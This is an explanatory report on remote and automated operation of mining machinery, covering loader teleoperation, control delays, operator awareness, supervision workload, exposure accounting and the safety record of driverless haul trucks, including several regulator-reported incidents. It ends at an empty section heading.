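# Remote Operation of Machinery in Dangerous Places with AI Assistance: Human Exposure and Gaps in Oversight

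## How remote operation works and how to measure the exposure it removes

Remote operation means controlling or supervising a machine from somewhere other than its seat, usually because sitting there would be dangerous. It dates from the mid-1940s, when Raymond Goertz developed the first arm that copied an operator's movements at a distance. According to *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* (2026), a review of the field, it is now used in nuclear decommissioning, deep-sea work, space exploration and heavy industry. People remain involved because machines still perform poorly on their own where sensors are unreliable and contact with the surroundings is hard to predict. Mining uses remote operation on a large scale. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) counted 183 publicly reported installations of autonomous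 and semi-autonomous fleets up to 2022.

A driver who operates a machine remotely cannot be hurt in the pit, but people still have to go in when a machine breaks down or gets stuck. The remote operator also knows less about the machine's surroundings than a driver in the cab would. Any claim that remote operation protects people therefore needs to account for the remaining exposure, meaning the time people spend where a hazard can harm them, and for what the operator can perceive from a distance.

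### Levels of control, with one loader

An underground loader, which miners call a load-haul-dump vehicle, scoops up broken ore, carries it along a tunnel and tips it out. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that semi-automated versions have gone into more than 50 mines since 2006.

The smallest step away from the cab is line-of-sight remote control, in which the operator stands back with a control box and watches the loader directly. This removes the jolting and the risk of being in the cab when rock falls on it, but the operator is still underground, on foot and close to a heavy machine.

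In teleoperation, the operator sees through cameras instead of directly and commands every movement from a control desk, which can be anywhere the network reaches. Some mines put the desk underground to keep the operator in contact with the rest of the crew, others put it on the surface, and at least one has a second control room in its company's city office.

With assisted control, software corrects or limits what the operator does. At Northparkes, an Australian mine, remotely driven loaders were hitting the walls of the draw points, the openings where they collect ore. Operators suggested using the laser scanners that the loaders already carried for navigation. The display now changes colour as the loader nears a wall, and the loader brakes automatically if it is about to hit one.

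In semi-autonomous operation, the loader carries out a set task alone. An operator fills the bucket by teleoperation, then switches the machine to semi-autonomous mode. The loader drives to the dump, tips its load and returns to the next loading point the operator has chosen. For most of the trip the operator is a remote supervisor, with whatever legal duties that role carries, and becomes a driver again at the end. One loader can therefore pass through three levels of control on every trip, so a single label for the whole machine is rather uninformative.

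A fully autonomous loader would fill its own bucket and take its work from planning software. Northparkes developed software that does part of this planning by working out the best extraction pattern in real time. Even machines sold as driverless tend not to be fully autonomous. Todd Pascoe, Shirley McGough and Janis Jansz, writing in the *World Safety Journal* (2022), classed driverless haul trucks as semi-automated because people take over the remaining tasks whenever a truck meets a situation its designers did not plan for.

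Much of the assistance on these machines is conventional automation. Programmed assistance follows rules that an engineer wrote, while learned assistance gets its behaviour from training on data. The wall brake at Northparkes needs only a programmed rule that applies the brakes if the scanner measures less than a certain distance. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) uses a neural network, a trained model, to help a remote driver. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* describes other learned methods, including one that redraws a delayed camera picture as it should look now and several that infer from noisy signals what the operator is trying to do.

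The distinction matters most when a mine operator decides whether to trust the software. An engineer can read a written rule and test it at its limits. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that testing can reveal flaws in any software but never prove that none remain, and they consider this "particularly true if machine learning is involved".

### One control cycle, and what goes missing

Suppose the operator is easing the loader into a pile of broken rock. A camera on the machine sends a picture over the mine's network to the operator's screen. The operator decides that the bucket is too high and moves a joystick. The command goes back over the network to the loader's control software, which drives the hydraulics to lower the bucket. The camera records the change and the cycle starts again.

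The operator first loses information at the camera, which covers only the direction it points and produces a flat picture that gives a poor sense of depth. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* lists obstruction, vibration and bad weather as further problems. It cites the dismantling of a nuclear cooling tower where fog, wind and slow video made cameras so unsatisfactory that a three-dimensional reconstruction from laser scans replaced them. Underground, the usual problem is dust. At Northparkes it built up on cameras and scanners until the automation failed, and the crews worked out a way to dump water on the lenses while the designers were still looking at on-board cleaning systems.

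The network then adds delay and can lose some or all of the signal. A machine that loses contact with its control system should make a programmed halt, called a loss-of-link stop. This prevents the loader from continuing to run without contact, but may leave it in a place that somebody must then enter.

Remote operators miss most of what a driver in the cab feels. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found that remote loader operators may not notice a rough roadway and so let the machines travel at speeds that increase unplanned maintenance. People do that maintenance, some of it perhaps in the tunnel, so losing the feel of the road can increase their exposure. Wheel spin was also hard to detect remotely and damaged the wheels, until Northparkes added a slip sensor and coloured the wheels on the operator's diagram. Operators also had difficulty judging when the bucket had touched the ground. One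 relied on an unintended cue, the shaking of the video picture when the bucket came down.

Remote operators seem to need the particular cue that a task depends on, in a form they can read at a glance, rather than a control desk that restores every lost sense. The Northparkes loaders carry microphones, but operators leave the sound off because the noise is a nuisance. In 2014, trials of a remotely driven bulldozer at the University of Queensland found that picture quality had the largest effect on performance and that a moving seat added nothing. Designers often learn which cue a task depends on only after something has been damaged.

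An operator's command passes through more stages than the operator sees. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which draws on a very large amount of robot operation, divides the control loop into the network link, the processing of the command, the response of the machine's parts and the return of the video. The delays from each stage add up. On heavy machinery, hydraulics add to the total, so the loop can be slow even when the network is fast.

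### What a delay is worth in metres

The basic arithmetic of latency is

distance travelled = speed × delay.

A loader moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 metres a second. If the picture is 0.3 seconds old when it reaches the operator and the operator's command takes 0.1 seconds to get back, the loader has moved 1.1 metres before the command arrives, not counting the operator's reaction time or the braking time. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* measured similar delays over a real wireless network, about 100 milliseconds from operator to vehicle and 300 in the other direction.

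The Longshou Mine in north-west China had much worse delays. It first ran its driverless underground electric locomotives over WiFi, which lost signal badly in winding tunnels, and video reached the surface as much as one or two seconds late. In People's Daily Online's *5G powers smarter mining with autonomous ore trains*, Zhao Peng, who directs the mine's transport section, said that this lag was enough for a locomotive to drift three to five metres, and he called the risk unacceptable. The figures are consistent, since three metres in one second and five metres in two correspond to speeds of about 11 and 9 kilometres an hour. On rails, "drift" presumably means that the train is further along the track than the operator believes.

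The mine responded with a privately configured 5G network. Ordinary 5G favours downloads, but a locomotive has to send large amounts of video up to the surface, so engineers reallocated the bandwidth and gave the locomotives dedicated channels. The first 5G locomotive began trial runs at the end of 2020, and former drivers now work in a surface control room. This account comes from state media, relies on company staff, and gives no measured delay for the new network. It reports a 20 per cent gain in efficiency from automatically switching the locomotive's powered end, which used to require the driver to walk to the other end. That changeover and the remote rail switches look like programmed automation, while the "5G + AI" image recognition that lines up ore loaders with rail cars is more likely to use machine learning.

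Delays well under a second harm control. The operator acts on an old picture, sees no effect, pushes further and then has to reverse the correction. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten people used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route while their commands arrived between 0 and 500 milliseconds late. As the delay grew, they slowed down and strayed further from the path, and both changes first became statistically significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Their brain activity changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they were already working harder before their driving got worse.

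Chen and colleagues propose a maximum allowable delay of 400 milliseconds because their measures levelled off there. That seems a poor basis for a limit, since performance had already deteriorated by 400 milliseconds. The levelling-off may mean only that the experiment, with ten young volunteers in a simulator, was too small to detect further harm.

A test on real machinery is more encouraging. *Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays* describes a trial by Skogforsk, the Swedish forestry research institute, using a full-size prototype forwarder, a vehicle that collects and carries logs. Operators moved logs with its crane, either from the cab or remotely through a virtual-reality headset, at delays of 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, and performed about the same in all conditions. However, they reported that the crane sometimes felt stuck during quick adjustments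 at the two longer delays, and somewhere between 200 and 600 milliseconds it became impossible to control normally. Depth perception remained worse than in the cab, and the crane occasionally seemed to jump by one or two metres in the headset.

The two studies largely agree that a practised operator loses little performance when the delay is below roughly 200 milliseconds, and that above this, performance worsens at a rate that depends on speed and on how fine the task is. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* cites driving experiments in which a round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds increased steering oscillations and lane departures, and other work suggesting that remote driving becomes nearly infeasible beyond 700 milliseconds. Software can recover some of the lost performance. In one experiment the review describes, a display that predicted the vehicle's present position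 cut completion time by up to 26 per cent under high latency. Network delay does not affect an automatic brake if the scanner, rule and brake are all on the machine, because the decision never crosses the network.

### Knowing what is going on

Even with a perfect link, the operator still has to make sense of the picture. Psychologists call this situation awareness, and Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A loader supervisor might see headlights on one camera, realise that they belong to a vehicle inside the exclusion zone (the area closed to people and manned vehicles) and work out that the loader will meet it at the next junction. Failing at any of these steps can lead to a collision.

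Operators can miss a problem even when the information is on their screens. The early Northparkes system made operators acknowledge many fault alarms that mattered only to commissioning engineers. They got used to dismissing the alarms, and at least once someone failed to react to a critical error. A supervisor can also miss a problem on one machine while looking into a fault on another. This is how a semi-autonomous dozer hit an excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in 2019.

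*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that supervising automation has the classic features of a vigilance task, in which a person must stay alert for a long time to catch rare, unpredictable events. People do this badly, though researchers disagree about why. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), Peter Hancock blames the displays used in laboratories, which bore people and give them no sense of control, and which real workplaces may not use. Joel Warm and his colleagues held that automation itself is responsible, because it turns an active operator into a monitor however good the display is.

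Better screens could solve most of the problem if Hancock is right, but if Warm is right, each increase in autonomy makes the remaining human task harder to do well. The loader example suggests that both are partly right. An operator who has to fill a bucket every few minutes has active work to do regularly, which probably helps. If the loader fills its own bucket, the job becomes almost pure monitoring, just when the mine is relying on the supervisor to handle the rarest and strangest events.

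Manual skills are also likely to deteriorate without practice, according to Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, who say this matters only if the operating plan ever calls for manual control. Most plans do, because somebody has to drive a stopped machine out. Operators of the semi-autonomous loader stay in practice at filling buckets, but their tunnel driving skills lapse.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether touch could support awareness. They asked 18 people to monitor a simulated autonomous car and drone. About ten seconds into each trial, up to three other vehicles converged on the one being monitored. Participants had camera views alone, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both, and they completed questionnaires on their awareness and workload after each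 trial. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with cameras alone, and their workload did not rise. They reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone, which faced threats from above and below, than with the car.

The vest raised rated awareness even when the screens were off. This may be because vibration conveys direction efficiently, but it may also reflect a weakness in the measure. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which ratings on this questionnaire tracked people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. The participants were students and research staff who never had to intervene, and the runs were too short to show how well the vest would work hours into a night shift. On a working loader, the vest would also vibrate only for hazards that the sensors had detected.

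### How many machines can one person supervise?

Employers want one supervisor to look after several machines, and there is a standard estimate of how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, the period for which a machine goes on working acceptably after its operator stops attending to it. They compare this with the time that each intervention takes:

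machines per person = (neglect time ÷ intervention time) + 1.

The "plus one" is the machine the operator is currently handling. In an invented example, a loader can travel, dump and return in six minutes without help, and the operator takes two minutes to fill its bucket. One person can then run 6 ÷ 2 + 1 = 4 loaders. Each loader needs the operator for two minutes in every eight, so four take up all of the operator's time.

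Treating the formula's result as a staffing level is a problem because it gives the point at which the operator has no time left for anything unexpected. Crews at Northparkes found that one person could control four loaders but it was too tiring, and they settled on three as the best number.

It also assumes that the machines need help one at a time. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) lists this among the ideal conditions, along with the absence of false alarms. If the four loaders in the example needed attention at random moments, two or more would need the operator at once about 26 per cent of the time. With three loaders, the figure is about 16 per cent. Both figures are underestimates, because a machine that has to wait still needs attention while it waits.

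An operator's average workload does not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait, as *Reverse to Advance* (2026) warns. The paper timed a robot in a laboratory task that ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of human help. The formula would assign more than 100 such robots to one person, but the paper estimates only that ten of them would occupy an operator for 8.5 per cent of the time.

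Other estimates vary widely with the task:

- *Plan or not* (2014) arrived at 1.66 robots per person in a search-and-rescue exercise, and 2.30 when the robot had planning software.
- *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports an earlier finding by Olsen and Wood that the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight.
- *FleetScape* (2026) found that each of its inspection drones needed a person about every 263 seconds. Manual control took about 38 seconds and replanning a route about 51, which on their own would allow five to seven drones. Half of the interactions were take-offs that needed only about five seconds of attention, so the estimate for the actual mix is higher.

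Olsen and Goodrich add that intervention time grows with the number of machines, because the operator has to remember what each was doing. Trust also affects the result, since a wary operator intervenes sooner. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, most earlier studies did not separate monitoring from intervening. In its experiment, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles and handed any problem to a separate operator. This division of labour is worth considering for mines, because a supervisor who never has to take over a machine can keep watching the rest.

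The most serious limitation is that neglect time measures only how long a machine's work takes to fall below an acceptable standard. A loader travelling at full speed towards someone who has walked into the wrong tunnel still meets that standard. The formula therefore estimates how many machines a person can keep productive. Estimating how many a person can keep safe requires looking at the rare events that the average leaves out. Keeping people out of the tunnel makes that easier, which is one reason mines put autonomous loaders in exclusion zones.

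### Counting exposure

Whether all this protects anyone depends on who still goes in. For each group of people near the hazard, multiply

exposure = number of people × hours × hazard rate,

and add up the groups. The hazard rate is the expected harm per person per hour; for radiation it is the dose rate, and the total is the collective dose. Then

net reduction = exposure removed − exposure added.

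In a hypothetical pit, ten drivers each spend ten hours per shift in their cabs, where the hazard rate is set to 1. Remote operation takes all ten out of the pit, which removes 10 × 10 × 1 = 100 units of exposure. But two technicians now each spend an hour per shift on foot, cleaning sensors and recovering stopped machines, in a spot ten times as dangerous as the cabs. This adds 2 × 1 × 10 = 20 units, so the net reduction is 80.

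| Hypothetical case, per shift | Removed | Added | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians spend 1 hour each at hazard rate 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| They spend 5 hours each at hazard rate 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| They spend 1 hour each at hazard rate 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 hour each at rate 10, but the cabs were only a fifth as dangerous as assumed | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Advocates of automation are most likely to overlook the last row. If modern cabs already protected their drivers well, there was less exposure to remove, and a modest amount of maintenance on foot can cancel the gain. The total also does not show who bears the risk. In the first row, each driver used to carry ten units of exposure a shift, and each of the two technicians now carries ten. The site's total exposure falls by 80 per cent, but its two most exposed workers are no better off than a driver was. At two hours each,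 they would carry twice as much exposure as a driver did, and the site could still report a net reduction of 60 per cent.

Real figures for each term are scarce. For loaders, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that taking the driver out of the vehicle eliminates whole-body vibration and the risk of collision for that person. But they cite an estimate that automation in underground copper mines lowers exposure to diesel particles by only 16 to 20 per cent. They found no reports of injuries from autonomous loaders, and credit this partly to isolating the zones where the machines work. In some incidents, though, the isolation failed, and automated equipment started up in a closed area while people were still at another working face inside it.

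Slower work can add exposure too. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Development of Remote Cab Controller for Construction Machinery*, report that remote driving reached 80 per cent of in-person efficiency in short field tests. At that rate a job takes a quarter longer. The extra time doesn't make the operator less safe, but anyone who has to stay near the machine until the job is finished, such as a surveyor, is exposed for a quarter longer. Over a whole shift, however, remote operation can be more productive. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that loaders filled by remote control carry less in each bucket on average, but overall productivity is higher because the machines keep working through blasting and shift changes.

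## Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines

A haul truck carries ore or waste rock from an excavator, tips it out and drives back for the next load. It does this around the clock on roads the mine owns, which makes the job easier to automate than most driving. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, date the first commercial driverless trucks to 2008, in Chile and Australia. Protecting the people who still work around the trucks, in other vehicles or on foot, is the harder safety problem.

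### How a driverless truck finds its way

Before a truck can drive itself, someone has to build a digital model of the mine showing its roads, intersections, loading areas and dumps, and the lanes that trucks may use. Each truck works out its position from satellite signals and follows a pre-defined course, as Mining Monthly describes for Rio Tinto's fleet in Western Australia. Staff have to update the model as excavators change the shape of the pit.

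Suppose an empty truck is returning to an excavator. The control system assigns it a route and clears it to use the next stretch of lane. Screens around the site show that stretch as the truck's permission line, so other people can see where the truck is about to go. When the excavator is ready, a worker calls the truck into the loading area. Once loaded, the truck leaves on another assigned route.

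Water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles, usually with people in them, share the roads with the driverless trucks. Each carries a unit that reports its position. The control system projects a boundary around the vehicle, sometimes called a safety bubble, that the driverless trucks must not enter. A screen in the cab shows the driver the trucks and their permission lines. The trucks rely on their own sensors, including laser scanners, to detect obstacles that carry no unit, such as fallen rocks.

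A driverless truck responds to trouble in stages. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe one whose rear wheels lost grip in 2017 as it went down a ramp at 47 kilometres an hour. It braked moderately at first and applied its emergency braking only after leaving its programmed path. A truck also brakes when another vehicle crosses its permission line, and it may go into exception mode, in which it applies all its brakes and waits. If it loses contact with the control system, it makes a loss-of-link stop.

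The control-room operator supervises the trucks remotely, sending them to particular places and dealing with the ones that stop. People around the mine still do other work. Pascoe et al. (2023), in *From truck driver to systems engineer*, interviewed 25 employees face to face at a Western Australian mine about the work left for them once the trucks drove themselves. The employees mentioned building the virtual mine model, calling trucks in to load and clearing objects that the trucks had detected. They had also developed local workarounds for situations the designers had not planned for. Job titles alone do not show how much exposure this work involves, because clearing an object can mean dismissing a false detection from a desk or driving out to move a rock.

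These trucks need only programmed automation to follow a surveyed lane, reserve a stretch of road and brake when two boundaries overlap, although companies often sell them as artificial intelligence. A learned model could help detect obstacles, for instance by telling a rock from a cloud of dust. The incidents that regulators have described in detail arose from problems with lanes, operating modes and brakes.

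### Where the trucks are, and where the evidence comes from

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give a world total of 1,070 driverless haul trucks in 2022, about two-thirds of them in Australia. *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026), by the market research company GlobalData, counts 5,684 in July 2026, about two-thirds of them (3,843) in China. The largest owner, Guanghui Energy, and the leading manufacturer, Tonly, are both Chinese. Komatsu and Caterpillar rank third and fourth among manufacturers.

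The 2026 total includes trucks that are ready for autonomy but still have drivers, so the number running without drivers is lower. LM Neuquén's *Así son los enormes camiones autónomos que cambian la minería* reported that GlobalData counted 3,832 trucks in operation in July 2025 and projected more than 5,000 by 2030. By these figures, the fleet grew by 48 per cent in a year and passed the 2030 projection four years early, but some of that growth may come from a change in what GlobalData counted.

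Little is publicly known about accidents with driverless haul trucks in China, where many of the trucks now operate. Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident reports internationally and visited ten mines in four countries, but could get detailed descriptions of incidents only from Australia. Almost all the safety evidence therefore comes from Australia, which now has a minority of the trucks. That evidence may not apply to China, where different manufacturers supply most of the fleet and mines may be stricter or laxer about separating people from trucks.

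### How much safer are they?

Haulage accidents cause a large share of mining deaths. KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*, a local news report on a haul truck accident in Arizona, cites federal Mine Safety and Health Administration figures showing that powered haulage accounted for 13 of the 33 mining deaths in the United States in 2025, but only 426 of the 4,792 non-fatal injuries. Roughly one in 34 people hurt in haulage accidents died, compared with one in 219 of those hurt in other ways.

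Powered haulage also covers shuttle cars, locomotives and front-end loaders, so the 13 deaths are the most that driverless trucks could have prevented that year. Because powered haulage causes few injuries but many deaths, a count of incidents is also a poor measure of danger. A mine could halve its minor accidents without changing the risk of the rare collision in which a haul truck drives over a light vehicle.

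Mining companies and manufacturers make much stronger claims. Brandon Craig, who ran BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, told investors that the company's Jimblebar mine, which used driverless trucks, had 75 per cent fewer collision incidents than its mines without them, according to *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* in the mine safety journal AMSJ. The manufacturer Komatsu claims "zero system related injuries" on its *Autonomous Haulage System* page. The main academic evidence comes from Todd Pascoe's doctoral research at Curtin University. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) compared manned and driverless trucks at a single mine.

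| Who counted | Result for driverless trucks | What they counted | Denominator | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BHP, quoted by AMSJ | 75 per cent fewer | Collision incidents | Not stated | BHP mines without driverless trucks |
| Rio Tinto, cited by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues | About a tenth as many | Collision near misses | Not stated | Rio Tinto sites with manned trucks |
| Komatsu | None | "System related" injuries | 5.3 billion tonnes moved by 579 trucks at 19 sites | None |
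| Pascoe and colleagues | 866 against 968 | Safety-related incidents | Million hours driven | Manned trucks at the same mine |

BHP's figure compares different mines. Jimblebar opened fairly recently, so its planners may have given it wider roads or simpler traffic than older pits have, which would reduce collisions with or without drivers. Craig was also making a case to investors for automating about 85 per cent of ore haulage, and he cited lower haulage costs in the same briefing. The figure could still be right, but to check it an outsider would need BHP's definition of a collision incident and the hours driven at each mine.

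Komatsu's figure of zero "system related" injuries is hard to interpret because someone has to decide which injuries the system caused. If a driver misreads a screen and pulls out in front of a truck, Komatsu could attribute any injury to human error. Komatsu's *AHS and Safety*, paid content in a trade magazine, omits the qualification and claims no injuries related to driverless haul trucks since 2008. If that claim covers the whole industry, it is false, because a collision with a driverless truck in 2014 injured the driver of a water cart. If it covers only Komatsu's own trucks, it cannot be checked against the regulator's report on that collision, which does not name the mine or the manufacturer.

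Tonnes are also the wrong denominator. The people at risk are those who work near the trucks, so the useful figure is the number of hours they spend there. When nobody has been hurt, a standard rule of thumb gives the highest injury rate that the data can still reasonably allow:

upper limit (95 per cent confidence) = 3 ÷ hours of exposure.

If people had worked 100,000 hours near the trucks, a record of zero injuries would be consistent with a rate of up to 30 per million hours. If they had worked 10 million hours, the upper limit would fall to 0.3. Moving 5.3 billion tonnes must have taken a great many truck-hours, but people could have spent few or many hours near the trucks, depending on how the mines separated their traffic.

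### What the Curtin study found

Pascoe's thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was by its own account the first evaluation of its kind. It compared the causes of recorded incidents with the experiences of workers who dealt with the trucks. For the published comparison, Pascoe and colleagues classified 998 safety-related incidents at a Western Australian mine that began operating in 2013, using the incidents' characteristics and investigators' findings. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify the mine as Jimblebar, which BHP also cites.

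Over the financial years 2014 to 2018, driverless trucks had about 11 per cent fewer incidents per hour than manned ones. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Even if the 998 incidents had been split evenly between the two kinds of truck, which would make a difference easiest to detect, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 13.

The causes differed more than the rates did between manned and driverless trucks. The most common hazard with manned trucks was the driver's lack of awareness. With driverless trucks, it was the condition of the haul road, including objects on it, whether or not the truck had identified them. Pascoe and colleagues conclude that automation changed the mine's risks but did not eliminate them.

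An 11 per cent difference and BHP's 75 per cent can both be correct for Jimblebar. BHP counted only collisions, while Pascoe and colleagues counted every safety-related incident and used a different comparison group. A truck that slides off its lane or hits a rock is included only in the second count.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite the same study for a third figure, a fall of more than 90 per cent in Jimblebar's overall incident rate over the four years spanning the introduction of driverless trucks. Replacing trucks that average 968 incidents per million hours with trucks that average 866 could not produce such a fall. Most of it must reflect change over time, perhaps because a new mine and its crews were settling in or because the driverless system was improving. The 90 per cent figure therefore overstates the effect of removing drivers.

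Incident rates may understate the benefit of driverless trucks, because a rollover counts as an incident whether or not there is a driver in the cab to be injured. In 2018 a driverless truck slid on a ramp, turned through about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side, which could easily have killed a driver. Earlier that year lightning struck another truck and a tyre exploded. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say that automation may have prevented a serious accident in that case, although the regulator recorded it as a potentially serious occurrence.

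A fair comparison would follow the same mine, or closely matched mines, before and after the switch to driverless trucks, using one definition of an incident. It would also allow for differences in reporting, because a driverless truck presumably records every hard stop, while a near miss between two manned trucks may go unrecorded unless a driver mentions it. Most importantly, it would count serious injuries and near misses per hour for everyone in the pit, including road crews and the people who recover stopped trucks. None of the published comparisons does this. Driverless trucks very probably protect the people who used to drive them, but their effect on everyone else's safety is unknown.

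Incident reports give some idea of where danger remains. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues sorted 53 summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks that the Western Australian regulator published between 2010 and 2021. The most common type, with 18 cases, was a manned vehicle entering a truck's permission line, and seven of those ended in a collision. Another ten involved a loss of grip on wet roads. The regulator publishes the summaries to raise industry awareness, so they don't show how often incidents happen and may not be representative.

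### The turn that existed only in the software

The collision that injured the water-cart driver happened on a night shift in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how a control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and make a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop were in the control system but had no signs or markings on the ground, and nobody had told the drivers of manned vehicles about the new route.

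The driver of the oncoming water cart saw the truck turn across his path and tried to get clear, but the two vehicles collided. He suffered minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged. The truck had detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time.

At that speed a truck covers 40,000 ÷ 3,600 = 11.1 metres every second. The distance it needs to stop is

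stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration).

WorkSafe WA does not give the truck's response time or deceleration. If the truck was travelling at 40 km/h, took one second to respond and slowed at two metres per second squared, it would travel 11 metres before its brakes took hold and another 31 before it stopped, or 42 metres in all. If the water cart was also travelling at 40 km/h, the gap between them would close at 22 metres a second. A sensor that detects a vehicle only once it has entered the truck's path can reduce the force of such a collision, but often cannot prevent it.

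Preventing the incident depended on the cart driver knowing about the turn beforehand. He had a screen for monitoring the truck's path, but WorkSafe WA says only that he was not fully aware of where the truck was planned to go. It lists inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads as a contributory cause. The control-room operator had an accurate view of the software's map but could not tell from it that the map no longer matched what a driver in the pit could see.

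Later incidents suggest that the screen is a weak safeguard even when it works. In one, a light-vehicle driver was zooming out on the screen to find the truck's permission line when he looked up and saw the truck's headlights turning towards him. The vehicles stopped between five and ten metres apart. Another driver was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats, outside his normal field of view, when his vehicle's boundary crossed the lane of an empty truck, leaving a gap of about four metres. A water-cart driver dazzled by a lighting tower checked the display, misread the truck's position and stopped three metres from the truck.

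In all these cases, the manned vehicle's driver had to check a map on a screen as well as the view through the windscreen, just when looking away from the road was most dangerous. In a manned fleet, a driver can watch an approaching truck slow down or signal, or call its driver on the radio. Western Australia's code of practice advises mines to separate driverless and manned traffic where possible, according to Mining Monthly, which would spare drivers this task. However, until water trucks and graders are driverless too, people still have to drive them on the roads they maintain.

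### Boarding a truck that is only waiting

If a truck stops because it has lost its communication link and stays halted, someone has to go out to it. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* relays the Western Australian regulator's account of a near miss in this situation.

A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to board them and drive them out by hand. The trucks were still connected, although everyone assumed that they had lost their connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the control system had projected a safety bubble around those vehicles that held the trucks in exception mode.

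As the operators approached, somebody deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. This removed the bubble that had kept the trucks waiting, so they resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into one truck's cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck went past.

The programmed logic probably worked as its designers intended. A truck stays in exception mode until the condition that caused it clears, and may then resume by itself. Suspended mode was the safe state for boarding. Apart from its mode lights, a stationary truck looks the same from the ground whether or not it is about to move. The operators did not look at the lights, and nothing on the trucks could detect a person about to climb aboard. The regulator also found that staff did not clearly understand how the trucks behaved in each mode, and that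 earlier communication faults may have made the operators less wary.

It would help if a truck that stopped for any communications fault stayed stopped until a person released it. Recoveries would take longer, which would reduce production and perhaps keep workers on the ground for longer. The delay seems worth accepting, because otherwise workers must correctly diagnose a network fault to know whether they can safely walk up to a haul truck.

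In another case, in February 2019, a reversing truck at a Fortescue Metals mine stopped when its communications failed. According to a press account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, its laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it when coverage returned, and it stayed where it was, but then it restarted and reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues disagree, and point out that an occupied light vehicle could have been there instead.

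Recovering a stopped truck can be dangerous even when it stays put. In another incident, a truck stopped on a ramp, and the mine opened a single lane so that other driverless trucks could pass. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided. The worker was in the cab during the collision, although automation was supposed to make it unnecessary for anyone to be there.

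### Wet roads at Jimblebar

On 16 March 2019, two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. An empty truck lost its grip and slid into the path of a loaded one. The empty truck was moving at about 14 kilometres an hour and the loaded one at 27, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. No one was injured because nobody was in either truck.

Mines can slow their driverless fleets in bad weather, but BHP told the regulator that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the storm arrived suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring the mine to have adequate controls while the investigation continued. Andrew Chaplyn, the state's director of mine safety, said that operators control these systems from rooms at the mine and in Perth, and stressed that somebody must check local conditions.

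At Jimblebar, control room staff had taken over from drivers the job of deciding when to slow down in the rain. They had to learn that the road was slippery and then impose a speed limit on the trucks, which could detect a loss of grip only after it had begun. In the 2017 case on the ramp, where staff had probably put too much water on the road, the truck stopped against a bank of earth nine seconds after it first slipped, with emergency braking applied for the last four seconds.

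An engineering review found that the truck on the ramp had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues remain concerned, because braking hard during a slide may be the wrong response. A programmed rule to brake whenever a truck leaves its lane makes sense on a dry road, but on a wet road the truck may be leaving its lane because its tyres have lost grip, and more braking can lengthen the slide. In the stopping-distance example above, halving the deceleration to represent a slippery surface increases the distance from 42 metres to 73.

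These slides have so far involved only driverless trucks, but they could become more dangerous if people driving nearby rely on the trucks to stop, and the incident reports suggest that some may. In one case, a light vehicle continued through an intersection while a truck was turning across it, and passed less than ten metres from the truck after the truck had stopped. The driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that he trusted the truck to brake. A record of zero injuries would encourage other drivers to do the same. If they do, someone could be killed the first time a truck cannot stop on a wet night.

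### The fall at Centinela

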